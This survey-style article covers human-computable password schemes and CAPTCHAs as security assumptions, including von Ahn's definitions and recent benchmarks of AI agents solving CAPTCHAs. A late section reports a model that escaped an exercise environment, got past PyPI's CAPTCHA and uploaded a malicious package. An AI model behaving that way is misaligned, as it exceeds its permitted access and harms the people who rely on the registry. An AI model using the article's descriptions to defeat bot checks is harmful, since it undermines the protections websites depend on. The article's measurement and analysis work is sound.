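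To attract other attackers, the researchers published 18 challenges with a prize of $20 each and announced them at two conferences. By September 2016, their own solver had solved one, which had 30 secret digits and 300 published answers. Nobody had claimed the other 17, and no later solution appears in the work discussed here. The prizes totaled only $360, so it is hard to know whether anyone tried seriously.

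### Counting steps in the head

The claim that people can compute this function relies on a separate model, in which a person can add two digits, recall the digit for a picture, and look up a position in a table of ten. The person has three slots of short-term memory, one for the running total, one for the next digit, and one free for working. An answer takes nine steps: five recalls, three additions and one look-up. Blocki and colleagues conjectured that the time a person takes equals the number of steps multiplied by a small constant specific to that person.

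The evidence given for a constant of one second or less per step was that Blocki, after some practice, took 7.5 seconds per answer with a nine-step function. He also took 7.5 seconds with a second function, but it has nine steps too, so the timings can't show whether time grows in proportion to steps, even for him. The timings came without an error rate. At his speed, a ten-digit password takes 75 seconds.

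Blocki memorised digits for 100 pictures in about two hours. He and his coauthors used a model of forgetting to estimate how much rehearsal other people would need. It predicted that a typical user with 100 pictures would need about two extra rehearsals in the first year, since logging in is itself practice, and that someone who rarely logs in would need about 71. They didn't check this prediction on users either.

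Blum and Vempala (2020), in *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, gave a more general account that treats a person as a small computer. Long-term memory is slow to write and fast to read, and short-term memory holds two or three items. Psychologists often give a figure of about seven, but Blum and Vempala found only two or three usable during a calculation. They measure the effort of preparation and use separately. Preparation covers learning the method and memorising the secret, and may take up to two hours. Producing a password may take up to a minute, and its effort is measured by how many times the person reads from long-term memory, or reads or writes in short-term memory. When only the last digit of a sum is kept, adding 4 and 3 takes one step, while adding 4 and 9 takes two, because the person first gets 13 and then reduces it to 3.

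They use exact step counts, whereas computer scientists usually ask only how fast the number of steps grows. When the input length x is at most 25 characters, the exponential 10^(x/10) is smaller than the linear 10(x + 10), so the usual distinction between fast and slow methods is of little use for modeling a person. They also set an exact limit of 10^24 steps for an attacker.

The model makes schemes easy to compare on paper. In the simplest, the user memorises a digit for each letter and replaces each letter of the website's name with its digit, which takes three steps per letter. If A is 1, B is 2 and so on, keeping only the last digit of each number, GMAIL becomes 73192. A real user would pick random digits. In "Skip to My Lou", the user starts with the digit of the last letter, adds the digits of the name one by one, keeping only the last digit of each total, and writes down the total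 only when it is below 5. For GMAIL the totals are 9, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the password is 2324, which takes 28 steps.

Blum and Vempala measured security by Q, the number of random passwords an attacker must see before having a one in ten chance of guessing the next. Q is about 6.6 for the 500 most popular web domains, because by then the attacker has usually seen every letter in the next name. That number is small, but it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They hoped that variants of Skip to My Lou would also be hard to reverse, or would produce random-looking digits, but had no proof of either. *The Complexity of Human Computation* (Blum and Vempala, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, had already shown how to break their random-digit generator for ten-digit inputs in about 10^15 operations.

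### What a real attacker can do with leaked passwords

Q counts the passwords that an attacker with unlimited computing power needs, so an ordinary computer might need more. *Human-Usable Password Schemas* (Rosenfeld, 2016), an undergraduate thesis that appeared online in 2019, tested this on a scheme with two secret maps. The user turns each letter into a digit with the first map, adds the previous digit of the password, and passes the result through the second, which rearranges the ten digits. Earlier simulations of an unlimited attacker had given a Q of 6.91 for ten-letter names. Rosenfeld's constraint solver, allowed ten guesses at each new password, took less than a second and succeeded at password number 6.89 on average, so the user's extra work gave no added protection against an ordinary computer.

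Skip to My Lou was harder to break because the attacker doesn't know which totals the user left out. A password is consistent with about 180 sets of equations on average for a ten-letter name, and about 131,000 for a twenty-letter name. Rosenfeld wrote a special solver that broke the ten-letter version in five minutes at most, but at 15 letters it often failed after several days. Few websites have names that long, so the user would have to add a fixed string of letters to each name. The protection depends entirely on the solver being slow, because at 20 letters about four passwords contain enough information to identify the secret.

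### Sixty-six people and two simpler schemes

Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2018), in *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, ran the first user study of such methods. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each to one of two schemes. The participants were 21 to 55 years old and had good records of completing tasks.

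In the random-letter scheme, 32 people memorised a consonant for each of the first 20 letters of the alphabet. To make a password, they replaced each letter of a website's name with its consonant, skipped any letter after T, and added a fixed ending, so "amazon" might become "qjqdr8*A". In the three-word scheme, 34 people chose three words, such as "adjust flight computer", and replaced each letter with the next consonant after its first appearance in those words, so A becomes D and M becomes P. They replaced any letter missing from the words with a fixed spare letter.

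Both groups watched videos and practised on 15 invented website names. Participants took a median of 8 minutes to learn the random-letter scheme and another 13 to memorise its map, while the three-word scheme took 11 minutes in all. By the last five practice logins, they took 2.3 seconds per character with random letters and 3 seconds with three words. That makes 19 and 25 seconds for eight characters, so the paper's headline figure of under 20 seconds applies only to the random-letter scheme. Over the month, participants typed the right password within three tries in 98% of logins with random letters and 91% with three words.

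These success rates depend heavily on a button that displayed the user's secret. Samadi and colleagues let participants use it without penalty because they expected people to keep private notes otherwise. On day 4 they asked participants to write down the secret from memory. In the three-word group 70% recalled all three words, but in the random-letter group only 31% recalled at least 18 of the 20 letters. Most of the random-letter group could not have worked out an arbitrary password without looking up the secret.

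There were six follow-up sessions, the last about a month after training. Only 12 of the 32 people in the random-letter group and 14 of the 34 in the three-word group completed the last session. Three people in the first group and six in the second did so without pressing the button. Samadi and colleagues therefore conclude that at least 9% and 18% of people, respectively, can use the schemes. The true shares may well be higher, since people leave online studies for many reasons and may press a button out of caution when there is no penalty.

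The random-letter scheme has a Q of 6.6 and the three-word scheme a Q between 3 and 4, so a handful of stolen passwords is enough to break either. The strong security result is for a different function, which survived 1,000 leaked answers. Its only reported user is its first author, and it takes much more work. Each digit requires five recalls from a map five times as long as the random-letter scheme's, as well as the sums.

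The study also provides a check on timings that researchers measure on themselves. Rosenfeld had estimated from trials by the thesis's authors that an average user needs at least 0.3 seconds to apply a memorised map and 0.25 seconds to move to the next letter. By those figures, five computed characters and a three-character ending should take about four and a half seconds. The Mechanical Turk workers took four times as long, though more practice might have narrowed the gap.

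### Trenchcoat, and whether anyone uses these schemes

In the 2020 paper *Trenchcoat*, Ruthu Rooparaghunath, T.S. Harikrishnan and Debayan Gupta argued that earlier methods took so much effort that users abandoned them for simpler, insecure habits. Their four schemes use memories people already have. In "Memory Palace", the user imagines walking through a familiar place, turning left for each vowel in the website's name and right for each consonant. She takes a word for whatever she ends up facing and scrambles it with sums of letters and nearby keyboard symbols. In "Internal Sentence", she makes up a sentence linking the website to a rare word.

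There is no security reduction. The argument is that an attacker cannot compute the function because it depends on associations unique to each user. This replaces an assumption about what people can compute with one about how unpredictable their associations are. Rooparaghunath and colleagues estimated the passwords' randomness by treating each character as independent, and warned against reading the figures as proof of security. Internal Sentence scored highest, at 154 bits, although its passwords are made of ordinary words. A small neural network correctly predicted 58% of its characters, compared with 20% for Memory Palace.

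They tested the schemes, and an older one called Cue-Pin-Select, on 134 people aged 18 to 25 at an Indian university. Over a week, half of those who tried to reproduce an Internal Sentence password got at least one exactly right. The rate was 42% (19 out of 45) for Memory Palace and between 21% and 24% for the other three. Even the best of these rates is too low for everyday logins, because a person who fails to reproduce a password is locked out.

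There is little evidence that anyone uses such schemes outside a study, though use would be hard to detect because the website receives an ordinary password. At the end of their month-long study, Samadi and colleagues asked the remaining participants whether they had started using the scheme for their own accounts. A quarter of the random-letter group and 42% of the three-word group said yes. That is about nine people, all of whom had stayed to the end of a paid study, and the researchers caution that answers to such questions are usually greatly inflated.

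## The CAPTCHA as a cryptographic assumption

The schemes above require a person to memorise a secret and calculate with it, but a CAPTCHA only requires her to do something most people can already do, such as read a distorted word. In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues set out to prove such tests secure the way cryptographers prove login protocols secure. They assumed that a problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is hard, where a cryptographer would assume that a mathematical problem is hard.

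### The definitions

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of questions, D gives the probability of drawing each question, and f gives the right answer. For distorted text, S could be every image a given program can produce by picking a word and warping it, and f would map each image back to its word. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with probability above a threshold δ. They may take as long as they need, "even if we have to assume they will live hundreds of years".

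A program is a (δ, τ) solution to a problem if it takes at most τ steps per question and answers correctly with probability at least δ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is such a solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.

An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is a test that at least a fraction α of people pass with probability greater than β, and that comes with a reduction, a method for turning any program that passes with probability greater than η into a (δ, τ) solution of a hard AI problem. Here α is the share of people who can pass, whereas Hopper and Blum used α for the share of people excluded. The definition doesn't require β to be larger than η, but the test is useless if it isn't.

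Only the reduction can be proved. The values of α and β come from observation, and the hardness of the problem is a matter of expert opinion at a given date.

### What the reduction proves

The tests that Yahoo and Hotmail used belong to a family that von Ahn and colleagues called PIX. The computer picks an image, distorts it at random and asks for its label, such as the word it contains. Their theorem states that if labelling these distorted images is hard, the test is a CAPTCHA. The proof is immediate, because passing the test means labelling the images. The theorem does not show that a program able to pass Yahoo's test could also read text distorted in other ways, and von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had proved this.

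A second family, MATCHA, has a more substantial reduction. The computer shows a picture next to a distorted picture, and the user decides whether the second is a distorted copy of the first, which it is half the time. She fails if she answers incorrectly, passes if she correctly answers yes, and gets another round if she correctly answers no.

Suppose a researcher has a program that does well at this test, and she wants to find which of N pictures a distorted image came from. She runs the program on the image paired with each picture, collects the pictures for which it answers yes, and picks one of them at random. If the program passes the test with probability η, she is right with probability at least η/(1 + 2N(1 − η)). This guarantee shrinks as N grows because even a low rate of false matches produces many of them in a large collection. With 1,000 pictures, a program that passes 90% of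 the time guarantees her a success rate of only 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. To guarantee her a one-in-three chance, the program would have to pass 99.9% of the time. The paper's Theorem 1 puts the required pass rate for the same case at about 33%. That can't be right, because a program that always answers yes passes half the time, yet using it is no better than guessing.

Von Ahn and colleagues described MATCHA as somewhat impractical and PIX as very practical. Websites therefore adopted the family whose theorem proves less.

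### Why the code has to be public

An attacker on a CAPTCHA may know everything about the test except the random choices the computer makes each time. Von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) explain in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* that the P in CAPTCHA stands for "Public", which they meant as a guarantee of security rather than a rule about open-source software. Their example is a simple version of PIX in which the user sees six pictures of the same kind of object, taken from a labelled database, and must name the object. Programs of the time could not recognise the objects, but a program with a copy of the database could find the label by looking up the pictures. Randomly distorting the pictures before showing them prevents this.

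Without the rule against secret data, an attacker could pass a test without solving any AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues imagined a test that shows a paragraph either from a secret book or from the best text-generating program, and asks whether it makes sense. The test might separate people from programs quite well, but anyone who got hold of the book could write a program to pass it.

Public code also limits which problems a designer can use. The computer has to generate and grade questions that it couldn't answer itself. It does this by starting from the answer, picking a word and then distorting it. Not every hard AI problem can be set up this way. In 2004 nobody had found a suitable test based on understanding text, so people who could neither see nor hear had no CAPTCHA they could pass.

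### Objections the designers raised themselves

Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove that every program will fail a CAPTCHA, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that passes it. They also reported that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually, but replied that the same is true of factoring 1024-bit numbers. A quantum computer might do it, and Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer had already proposed a factoring machine that would cost about ten million dollars.

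The comparison is fair only for numbers of a fixed size. Larger numbers add far more work for the attacker than for the user, but von Ahn and colleagues conceded that AI problems have no adjustable size, or security parameter. They proposed giving several puzzles in a row instead. If the best program passes 10% of the time, it passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. But the user has to solve each extra puzzle too, so the added work falls on her as much as on the attacker.

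One argument for relying on CAPTCHAs is that websites can replace a broken one without any harm to its past uses. A user has to answer within a short time, so a program written later can't pass an old test. An encrypted file, by contrast, may have to stay secret for years. The argument is a good one for online polls and registration forms, but it doesn't apply to cryptographers' later proposals to protect stored data with CAPTCHAs.

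### Is a broken CAPTCHA a gain?

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not anyone breaks it, because either websites can use it to tell people from programs or someone has solved a useful AI problem. A fast factoring method would not bring a similar benefit, since it would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" argues that a solution to its image-recognition problems would be useful because it would let Alice send Bob hidden messages in pictures, even if a censor distorts every picture on the way. Alice and Bob share a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each picture's label. Alice draws a picture at random and sends it if it has the bit she wants. Otherwise she draws another and sends that one, whatever its bit. The right bit goes out about three-quarters of the time, so Bob recovers it by taking a majority vote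 over many pictures. To do this quickly, he needs a program that recognises distorted pictures.

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik soon wrote a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time, and von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as significant progress in text recognition. But Mori and Malik were researchers who published their method. A spammer with a working program has good reason to keep it secret, which would leave websites unprotected without advancing AI research. The program might also exploit a quirk in how one website draws its letters. Under the theorem for PIX, this would still be a solution, because the theorem covers only that website's images and distortions. Von Ahn and colleagues recognised this danger and urged researchers to look for methods that generalise. An attacker who gets other people to solve the puzzles needs no program at all. Even when a break does advance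 AI, it harms the website's owner and mostly benefits other people.

### Gap amplification

Requiring correct answers to several puzzles in a row makes people fail more often, as well as machines. Someone who solves 93% of puzzles gets eight in a row right only 56% of the time. A designer can avoid this problem by allowing some errors and setting the pass mark between the scores that people and machines usually get. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that this method, called gap amplification, can widen any gap between people and machines until it is nearly complete.

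Suppose the test has m puzzles, and a person solves each one with probability β and a machine with probability η. Their average scores are βm and ηm, so the distance between the averages grows in proportion to m. The random scatter around each average grows only with the square root of m. With the pass mark halfway between the averages, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a count of independent successes strays from its average, puts the chance of error on each side at no more than e^(−m(β − η)²/2). To reduce this to ε, the designer needs at most

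m = 2 ln(1/ε)/(β − η)²

puzzles, rounded up. Halving the gap therefore quadruples this number. Exact calculation gives smaller numbers than the bound. Von Ahn and colleagues printed a formula for the smallest m, but it adds up the machine's chances of failing where it should add up its chances of passing.

Suppose people solve 93% of puzzles and machines solve 35%, and the designer accepts a 5% chance each of rejecting a person and admitting a machine. With eight puzzles and a pass mark of six, a person passes 98.5% of the time and a machine 2.5%. Eight is the smallest number of puzzles that meets both limits. If machines improve to 90%, the designer needs about 930 puzzles and a pass mark of about 852. At ten seconds per puzzle, the test would take more than two and a half hours instead of 80 seconds. Adding puzzles cannot help once machines solve them more often than people do.

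The calculation assumes that a person's answers are independent and equally likely to be right, which fails for people who get tired. The calculation also treats 93% as every person's own success rate. If the figure is an average, people below it may be less likely to pass when there are more puzzles. Someone who solves 60% of puzzles passes a one-puzzle test 60% of the time, but gets six or more out of eight only 32% of the time. The definition allows this because amplification does not change α, the share of people who can pass.

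For machines, it is enough to set the puzzles one after another with fresh randomness, because the limit on a program's success at a new puzzle holds whatever it has learned from earlier ones. If the website shows all the puzzles at once, a program could work on them jointly, and its errors might no longer be independent. In *Chernoff-type direct product theorems*, Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets gave the first proof that a test with a pass mark still widens the gap between humans and programs in this case, using the CAPTCHA as an example. Jutla noted that the constants in their bound were rather weak, so a designer relying on it would need more puzzles.

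### Puzzles on a stolen laptop

Cryptographers soon found other uses for puzzles that only people can solve. A thief who steals a laptop encrypted with a password can have a program try millions of likely passwords. *Mitigating Dictionary Attacks on Password-Protected Local Storage*, by Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, proposed slowing the thief down by storing many puzzles on the disk without their answers. The user's password determines which few she has to solve, and the laptop computes the encryption key from the password and her answers. The thief then needs the answers to a different set of puzzles for each password he tries.

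In the proof, the user is an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any puzzle. The assumption about her is that she always gives the same answer to the same puzzle. Her answer doesn't have to match anyone else's, so a puzzle could be to pick which of several faces most resembles a relative. A second assumption is that no efficient program can distinguish her answer from one drawn at random from a set of plausible answers without human help.

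The thief might have human help, since an attacker can copy CAPTCHAs onto another website for its visitors to solve. Canetti and colleagues therefore gave him access to the same oracle and assumed the worst case, in which his helpers always answer exactly as the user would. But they limited the number of questions he could ask and assumed that he would be "conservative", asking only about puzzles stored on the disk. They admitted that this was simplistic and wrote that "we do not even have good models for describing honest human participants".

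In one worked example, a DVD holds a million puzzles, the user's password is one of a million likely ones, and she solves eight puzzles to unlock her data. Each answer is as hard for a program to guess as 16 random bits, so four unsolved puzzles leave 64 bits unknown. If a thief can get 10,000 of the puzzles solved, the chance that he has four or more of the eight answers he needs for the right password is at most 0.9%.

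Canetti and colleagues thought that 10,000 answers was a safe limit in most settings. However, *GOTCHA Password Hackers!* (Blocki, Blum and Datta, 2013) cites an estimate that spammers paid people $1 for every thousand CAPTCHAs they solved. At that price, 10,000 answers cost $10 and all one million cost $1,000, after which the puzzles offer no protection. The thief can also keep a copy of the disk until a program can solve the puzzles, so replacing a broken CAPTCHA does not help here.

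### Two people with no shared secret

Dziembowski used CAPTCHAs to let two people agree on an encryption key when they have no shared secret, no prior secure channel, and no authority to vouch for their keys. Normally, a man in the middle could impersonate each of them to the other. The protocol assumes that both users can solve CAPTCHAs and that the attacker is a machine that can't. Its main tool is a test in which each user checks that the other is human, but a machine taking part doesn't learn whether its partner is human. A person in the middle can still break the protocol, so it protects against automated interception of many conversations but not against a person who intercepts one conversation.

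In *Cryptography Using Captcha Puzzles*, Kumarasubramanian, Ostrovsky and colleagues pointed out that this proof, like that of Canetti and colleagues, covers only conservative attackers. They considered this limit unreasonable because an attacker can alter a CAPTCHA slightly without changing its answer, then ask a person to solve the altered version.

### Learning from the questions a machine asks

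Kumarasubramanian and colleagues replaced the limit with a new assumption, which they called human-extractability. A program receives one of two randomly generated puzzles. If it returns the right answer, it must have asked a person at least one question. The assumption is that an efficient procedure, with help from another person, can tell from these questions which puzzle the program received, with a negligible chance of error.

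CAPTCHAs can be used to build a commitment scheme, in which a sender fixes a hidden bit now and reveals it later. The receiver makes two puzzles, one for 0 and one for 1. The sender obtains the puzzle for her bit by oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides her choice from the receiver and the other puzzle from her. She gets a person to solve the puzzle and commits to the answer with an ordinary scheme. Anyone who saw what she asked that person could work out the bit. In practice nobody sees this, but security proofs for larger protocols often need a hypothetical party who can learn the committed value. Usually that party rewinds the sender to an earlier point and runs her again. Letting the party see what she asked makes rewinding unnecessary, which allows shorter protocols that remain secure when many run at once.

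The scheme models a person as someone who correctly solves any valid puzzle in a single step, however long the answer. To commit to k bits, the sender needs k puzzle answers, each k bits long. With k = 128, she would need 128 answers, each as long as 27 random letters. Kumarasubramanian and colleagues acknowledged that people might not be able to give such answers consistently, even for very small k. They also didn't know how to define a malicious person who cooperates with a computer in arbitrary ways.

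The results of Kumarasubramanian and colleagues also depend on who can consult people. They considered protocols that must stay secure when run alongside any other programs. If those programs can consult people only through the attacker, every task has a secure protocol. If they can consult people directly, most tasks have none. The second case seems more realistic, since outside the model anyone can show a puzzle to a friend. Kumarasubramanian and colleagues also suggested testing human-extractability by showing people a program's questions and asking them which of two puzzles it was working on, but they gave no results.

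### GOTCHAs and the inkblot study

Canetti and colleagues had to store their puzzles in advance because a laptop that generates a CAPTCHA also generates its answer, and a thief could repeat the process. Blocki and colleagues avoided this by having the user supply the answers. In their GOTCHA scheme, the server uses a new user's password to generate ten inkblots, and she gives each one a title, such as "evil clown". The server stores the titles in shuffled order. It also stores a hash (a scrambled value that is hard to reverse) of the password and the order together. To log in, the user types her password, sees the same inkblots and matches the titles to them. A wrong password produces different inkblots, which the titles don't fit.

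Unlike the oracle of Canetti and colleagues, the user in this model has a state of mind that changes over time, so she might give an inkblot a different title next week. The assumption about people is that a stated share of them can, at any later time, match their own titles to their inkblots with no more than a stated number of errors. The scheme's security also depends on a program being unable to tell the right inkblots from wrong ones using the titles, or to distinguish the user's matching from a sufficiently random one. Blocki and colleagues called assumptions of this kind ultimately "almost certainly false", since a brain can do the task, but thought they might hold against known methods. However, a thief who copied a password file in 2013 could still attack it with today's programs.

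"GOTCHA Password Hackers!" proves an upper bound on the probability that an attacker with a given budget finds the password, where the budget pays for both computing and human help. The theorem covers only attackers who ask people about inkblots generated from password guesses. It also assumes that the user chose her password from a list in which every entry was equally likely to be picked.

Blocki and colleagues tested the human assumption on Mechanical Turk. Seventy people each wrote titles for ten inkblots, and 58 returned ten days later to match the titles to the inkblots. Matching took 4.5 minutes on average. Seventeen of the 58 (29%) matched all ten correctly, and 40 (69%) matched at least five. Pay didn't depend on accuracy, so participants had little reason to try hard. None of the 18 who wrote their titles fastest matched all ten. Elaborate titles, such as "A happy guy on the ground,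 protecting himself from ticklers", rarely led to mistakes. A single test after ten days can't show that people would succeed after longer delays, though regular logins might help them remember.

Accepting imperfect answers makes the scheme easier to use but reduces the server's advantage over a thief. To admit users who make up to five errors, the server has to compute the hash for as many as 13,264 matchings close to the user's. A thief without human help has to try up to 3,628,800 matchings for each password, about 270 times as many. If the server accepts only perfect answers, it computes one hash per login and the thief has to do up to 3.6 million times as much work as the server, but 71% of the returning participants would have been locked out.

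## How the CAPTCHA assumption fared

Every use of a CAPTCHA, from a registration form to an encrypted disk, relies on the assumption von Ahn and colleagues made in 2003 that people usually pass and current programs usually fail. Researchers have since found that most people pass most tests, but that programs had overtaken people on distorted text by 2014 and had come close on many picture puzzles by 2026.

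### How well people do

Human pass rates vary by test. United Nations University cites research by the Baymard Institute in which people failed 8.66% of text CAPTCHAs at the first attempt, and nearly 30% when the answers were case-sensitive. Inside Science gives a human accuracy of 87.4% for the text version of reCAPTCHA. These figures are averages, and a 90% average could mean that everyone passes nine times in ten or that one person in ten never passes. The second case is worse for a website because the people who fail can't get in by trying again.

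Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, mainly measured how long people take to solve CAPTCHAs. They visited 200 popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them, and sliding puzzles and distorted text on 14 each. They had 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten kinds. Older participants were slower on every kind, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 65-year-old would need 3.6 seconds longer than a 25-year-old. Only 58 participants were 60 or older, so the estimate is least certain for that age group.

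In 2010, Elie Bursztein and colleagues had found a smaller effect of age, 0.03 seconds per year on text tests. Their study had more than 1,100 participants, and according to Searles and colleagues, the tests were often harder or slower than expected. People outside the United States typically took longer on tests in English. Participants with a PhD were the fastest group in Bursztein's study, but the later study found no link between education and speed.

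People also get faster with practice. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA's "I'm not a robot" checkbox in real use, found that people's first attempt took 35% longer than their tenth. First-year students were the slowest and final-year students the fastest. These delays are consistent with the definition, which allows people unlimited time, but puzzles on real websites expire.

Searles and colleagues did not compare their participants by disability, and all ten of their tests had a visual element, so their results can't show what share of blind people would pass.

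Searles and colleagues also tested whether people behave differently when a CAPTCHA interrupts another task. Half of the 1,000 people in their main experiment knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. The other half had signed up for a study of account creation and were shown a CAPTCHA each time they submitted a form. Average solving times differed between the groups by up to 57.5%, although the researchers warn that other differences between the groups may have contributed.

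In a follow-up experiment, between 18% and 45% of participants left after seeing the first CAPTCHA, depending on the pay and the setting. Participants creating accounts were 2.2 times as likely to leave as those who had come to solve CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues therefore apply their results only to people who are willing to solve CAPTCHAs. The definition doesn't account for customers who could pass but give up, even though the website loses them too.

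### Text first, then pictures

Distorted text worked as a CAPTCHA for about a decade, although Mori and Malik's program beat Yahoo's test soon after the 2003 paper. By 2014, according to Searles and colleagues, automated tools read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, better than the roughly 87% to 91% that people manage in the figures above.

In 2017 the company Vicarious announced a model that solved several kinds of text CAPTCHA more than half the time, including reCAPTCHA, which it solved 66.6% of the time. Earlier tools had scored higher, but Inside Science reports that the Vicarious model needed far fewer training examples and was less affected by small changes in spacing. It comes closer than the earlier tools to the general progress in AI that the designers had promised would come from breaking the test.

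Picture tests, such as choosing every square that contains a bus, replaced text tests on many websites. In September 2024 the paper *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* reported a program that passed 100% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI researchers demonstrate 100% success rate in bypassing online CAPTCHAs*.

### Agents that click and drag

Some websites moved on to puzzles with several steps, such as dragging a piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. AI agents can now attempt these puzzles, using a general-purpose model to choose each click, drag or keystroke from a screenshot of the web page.

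In May 2025 agents were still far behind people. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) assembled 225 puzzles of 20 types, leaving out plain text and static pictures because simple programs could already solve them. People passed 93.3% of the time. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40.0%, and the other eight scored between 5.0% and 25.0%. Each agent went through the 20 types only once, so o3's score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, but it was 53 points below the human score.

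Nine months later, several of the same researchers reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that newer models had closed most of this gap on some puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed "Select Animal" every time. On "Bingo", where the user swaps two squares to complete a row, leading models passed 80–90% of the time. The researchers then designed 27 new types of puzzle, which people passed 98.8% of the time and agents less than 10%.

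The new gap is partly due to how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They tested candidate types on models and people, and kept those that the people solved and the models failed. Any such selection produces a wide gap at the time. The result does show that designers could still find puzzles of this kind in early 2026, but the models used in the selection are no longer the strongest.

In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues published a more detailed comparison in *HLL*. HLL, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", is a set of ten puzzle types. To make the test harder, the researchers could surround the puzzle with distracting web content, make the puzzle itself more difficult, or check the agent's actions as well as its answer. The table gives average pass rates for the five strongest of the eight models. The other three scored 20.2% or less on clean pages.

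| Model | Clean page (10 types) | Cluttered page (10 types) | Harder puzzles (5 types) | Actions also checked (8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The averages hide large differences between types of puzzle. All five models read at least 97% of the distorted text on clean pages, but none scored above 55.5% at clicking small icons in order. A website that knew this could use only icon puzzles, but that would work only until a new model learned to solve them.

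Opus 4.6's score of 90.0% is close to the 93.3% that people scored on Open CaptchaWorld, though the comparison is rough because the puzzles are different. If the true gap is similarly small, gap amplification would take hundreds of puzzles per visitor.

The results in the last column of the table look better for websites. In these tests, the page records the agent's actions and accepts a correct answer only if the actions fit it, such as a continuous drag in a sliding puzzle. On the same eight puzzle types, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45.0% and took the lead. Opus 4.6 fell from 96.5% to zero on the task of restoring a scrambled picture.

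However, a CAPTCHA that checks actions assumes that people can find the answer, as an ordinary one does, and also that they move the way the designer expects. That includes people who have a tremor or navigate by keyboard, and researchers would have to test this assumption separately. Song and colleagues add that their checks don't reproduce everything a commercial bot detector does. The agents were general-purpose models, so an attacker who targeted one particular test would probably do better.

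Replacing a broken CAPTCHA may not protect a website for long. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, reproduces the abstract of a September 2026 paper about a program that learns as it goes and answers correctly 85.4% of the time across 16 image categories. The researchers simulated a year in which a website changed its images every month to defeat the program. The changes could reduce one component's accuracy to zero, but the program recovered every time. Von Ahn and colleagues had assumed that websites could replace a broken test, but this helps only if the new test lasts longer than it took to design.

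### A model that got stuck

One widely reported episode seemed to show that CAPTCHAs still work. In September 2026, Anthropic released the transcript of a cybersecurity exercise in which its Claude Mythos 5 model had reached the real internet because of a configuration error. The model tried to register with PyPI, a public library of Python software. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the CAPTCHA required for registration stumped the model.

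In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) quotes a press report of the model struggling with a CAPTCHA. It had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, and it went over the same images repeatedly, doubting each conclusion, until the challenge expired and it had to start over. According to Anthropic, the model eventually registered an account and uploaded a malicious package, which PyPI removed within an hour.

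Schneier contrasted the transcript with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. He concluded that it was hard to know what to believe. The game is a poor substitute for a real test because people find it hard too. One of Schneier's readers reported being stuck on level 4 because they couldn't tell which pictures counted as vegetables.

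The two accounts can both be true. A model that passes half the time will sometimes fail several times in a row, and those failures produce a longer transcript. Even a poor solver gets through if the website allows enough attempts. An agent that passes 5% of the time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call even a 50% pass rate a critical failure and want machine pass rates near zero. The pass rates in these benchmarks therefore mean little for security unless the website limits how often a visitor can try.

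A chatbot's failure is also weak evidence that a test is hard for machines, because the definition covers every current program and an attacker will use the best one. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes how two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences tested chatbots on ten puzzles in which the user turns a picture until it lines up. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven, taking 67 seconds. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each, about what they would get by guessing among eight possible answers. The researchers' own short program, which used decades-old mathematics and no AI model, solved all ten in a tiny fraction of a second each.

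The results for reCAPTCHA follow the same pattern. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the image challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. A specialised program had already passed all of them in 2024, so judging reCAPTCHA by the general-purpose models alone would have greatly overstated its security.

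### People who solve tests for bots

A bot can also pass a CAPTCHA by forwarding it to a person. Searles and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", sweatshop-like operations that pay people to solve tests for bots. Bursztein's team recruited some of its participants from such farms, so the farms were already established by 2010.

The definition does not cover attackers who use human workers to solve the puzzles. If the attacker's program is a short script that passes each puzzle to a worker, the definition's reduction produces another script that relies on a worker. This is no advance in AI, and it is consistent with what experts believe about hard problems. The theorem remains true, and the test even works in a narrow sense, since a human did answer the question. But the test was meant to show the website's operators whether a human was opening the account, and the answer to the puzzle is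 no evidence of that.

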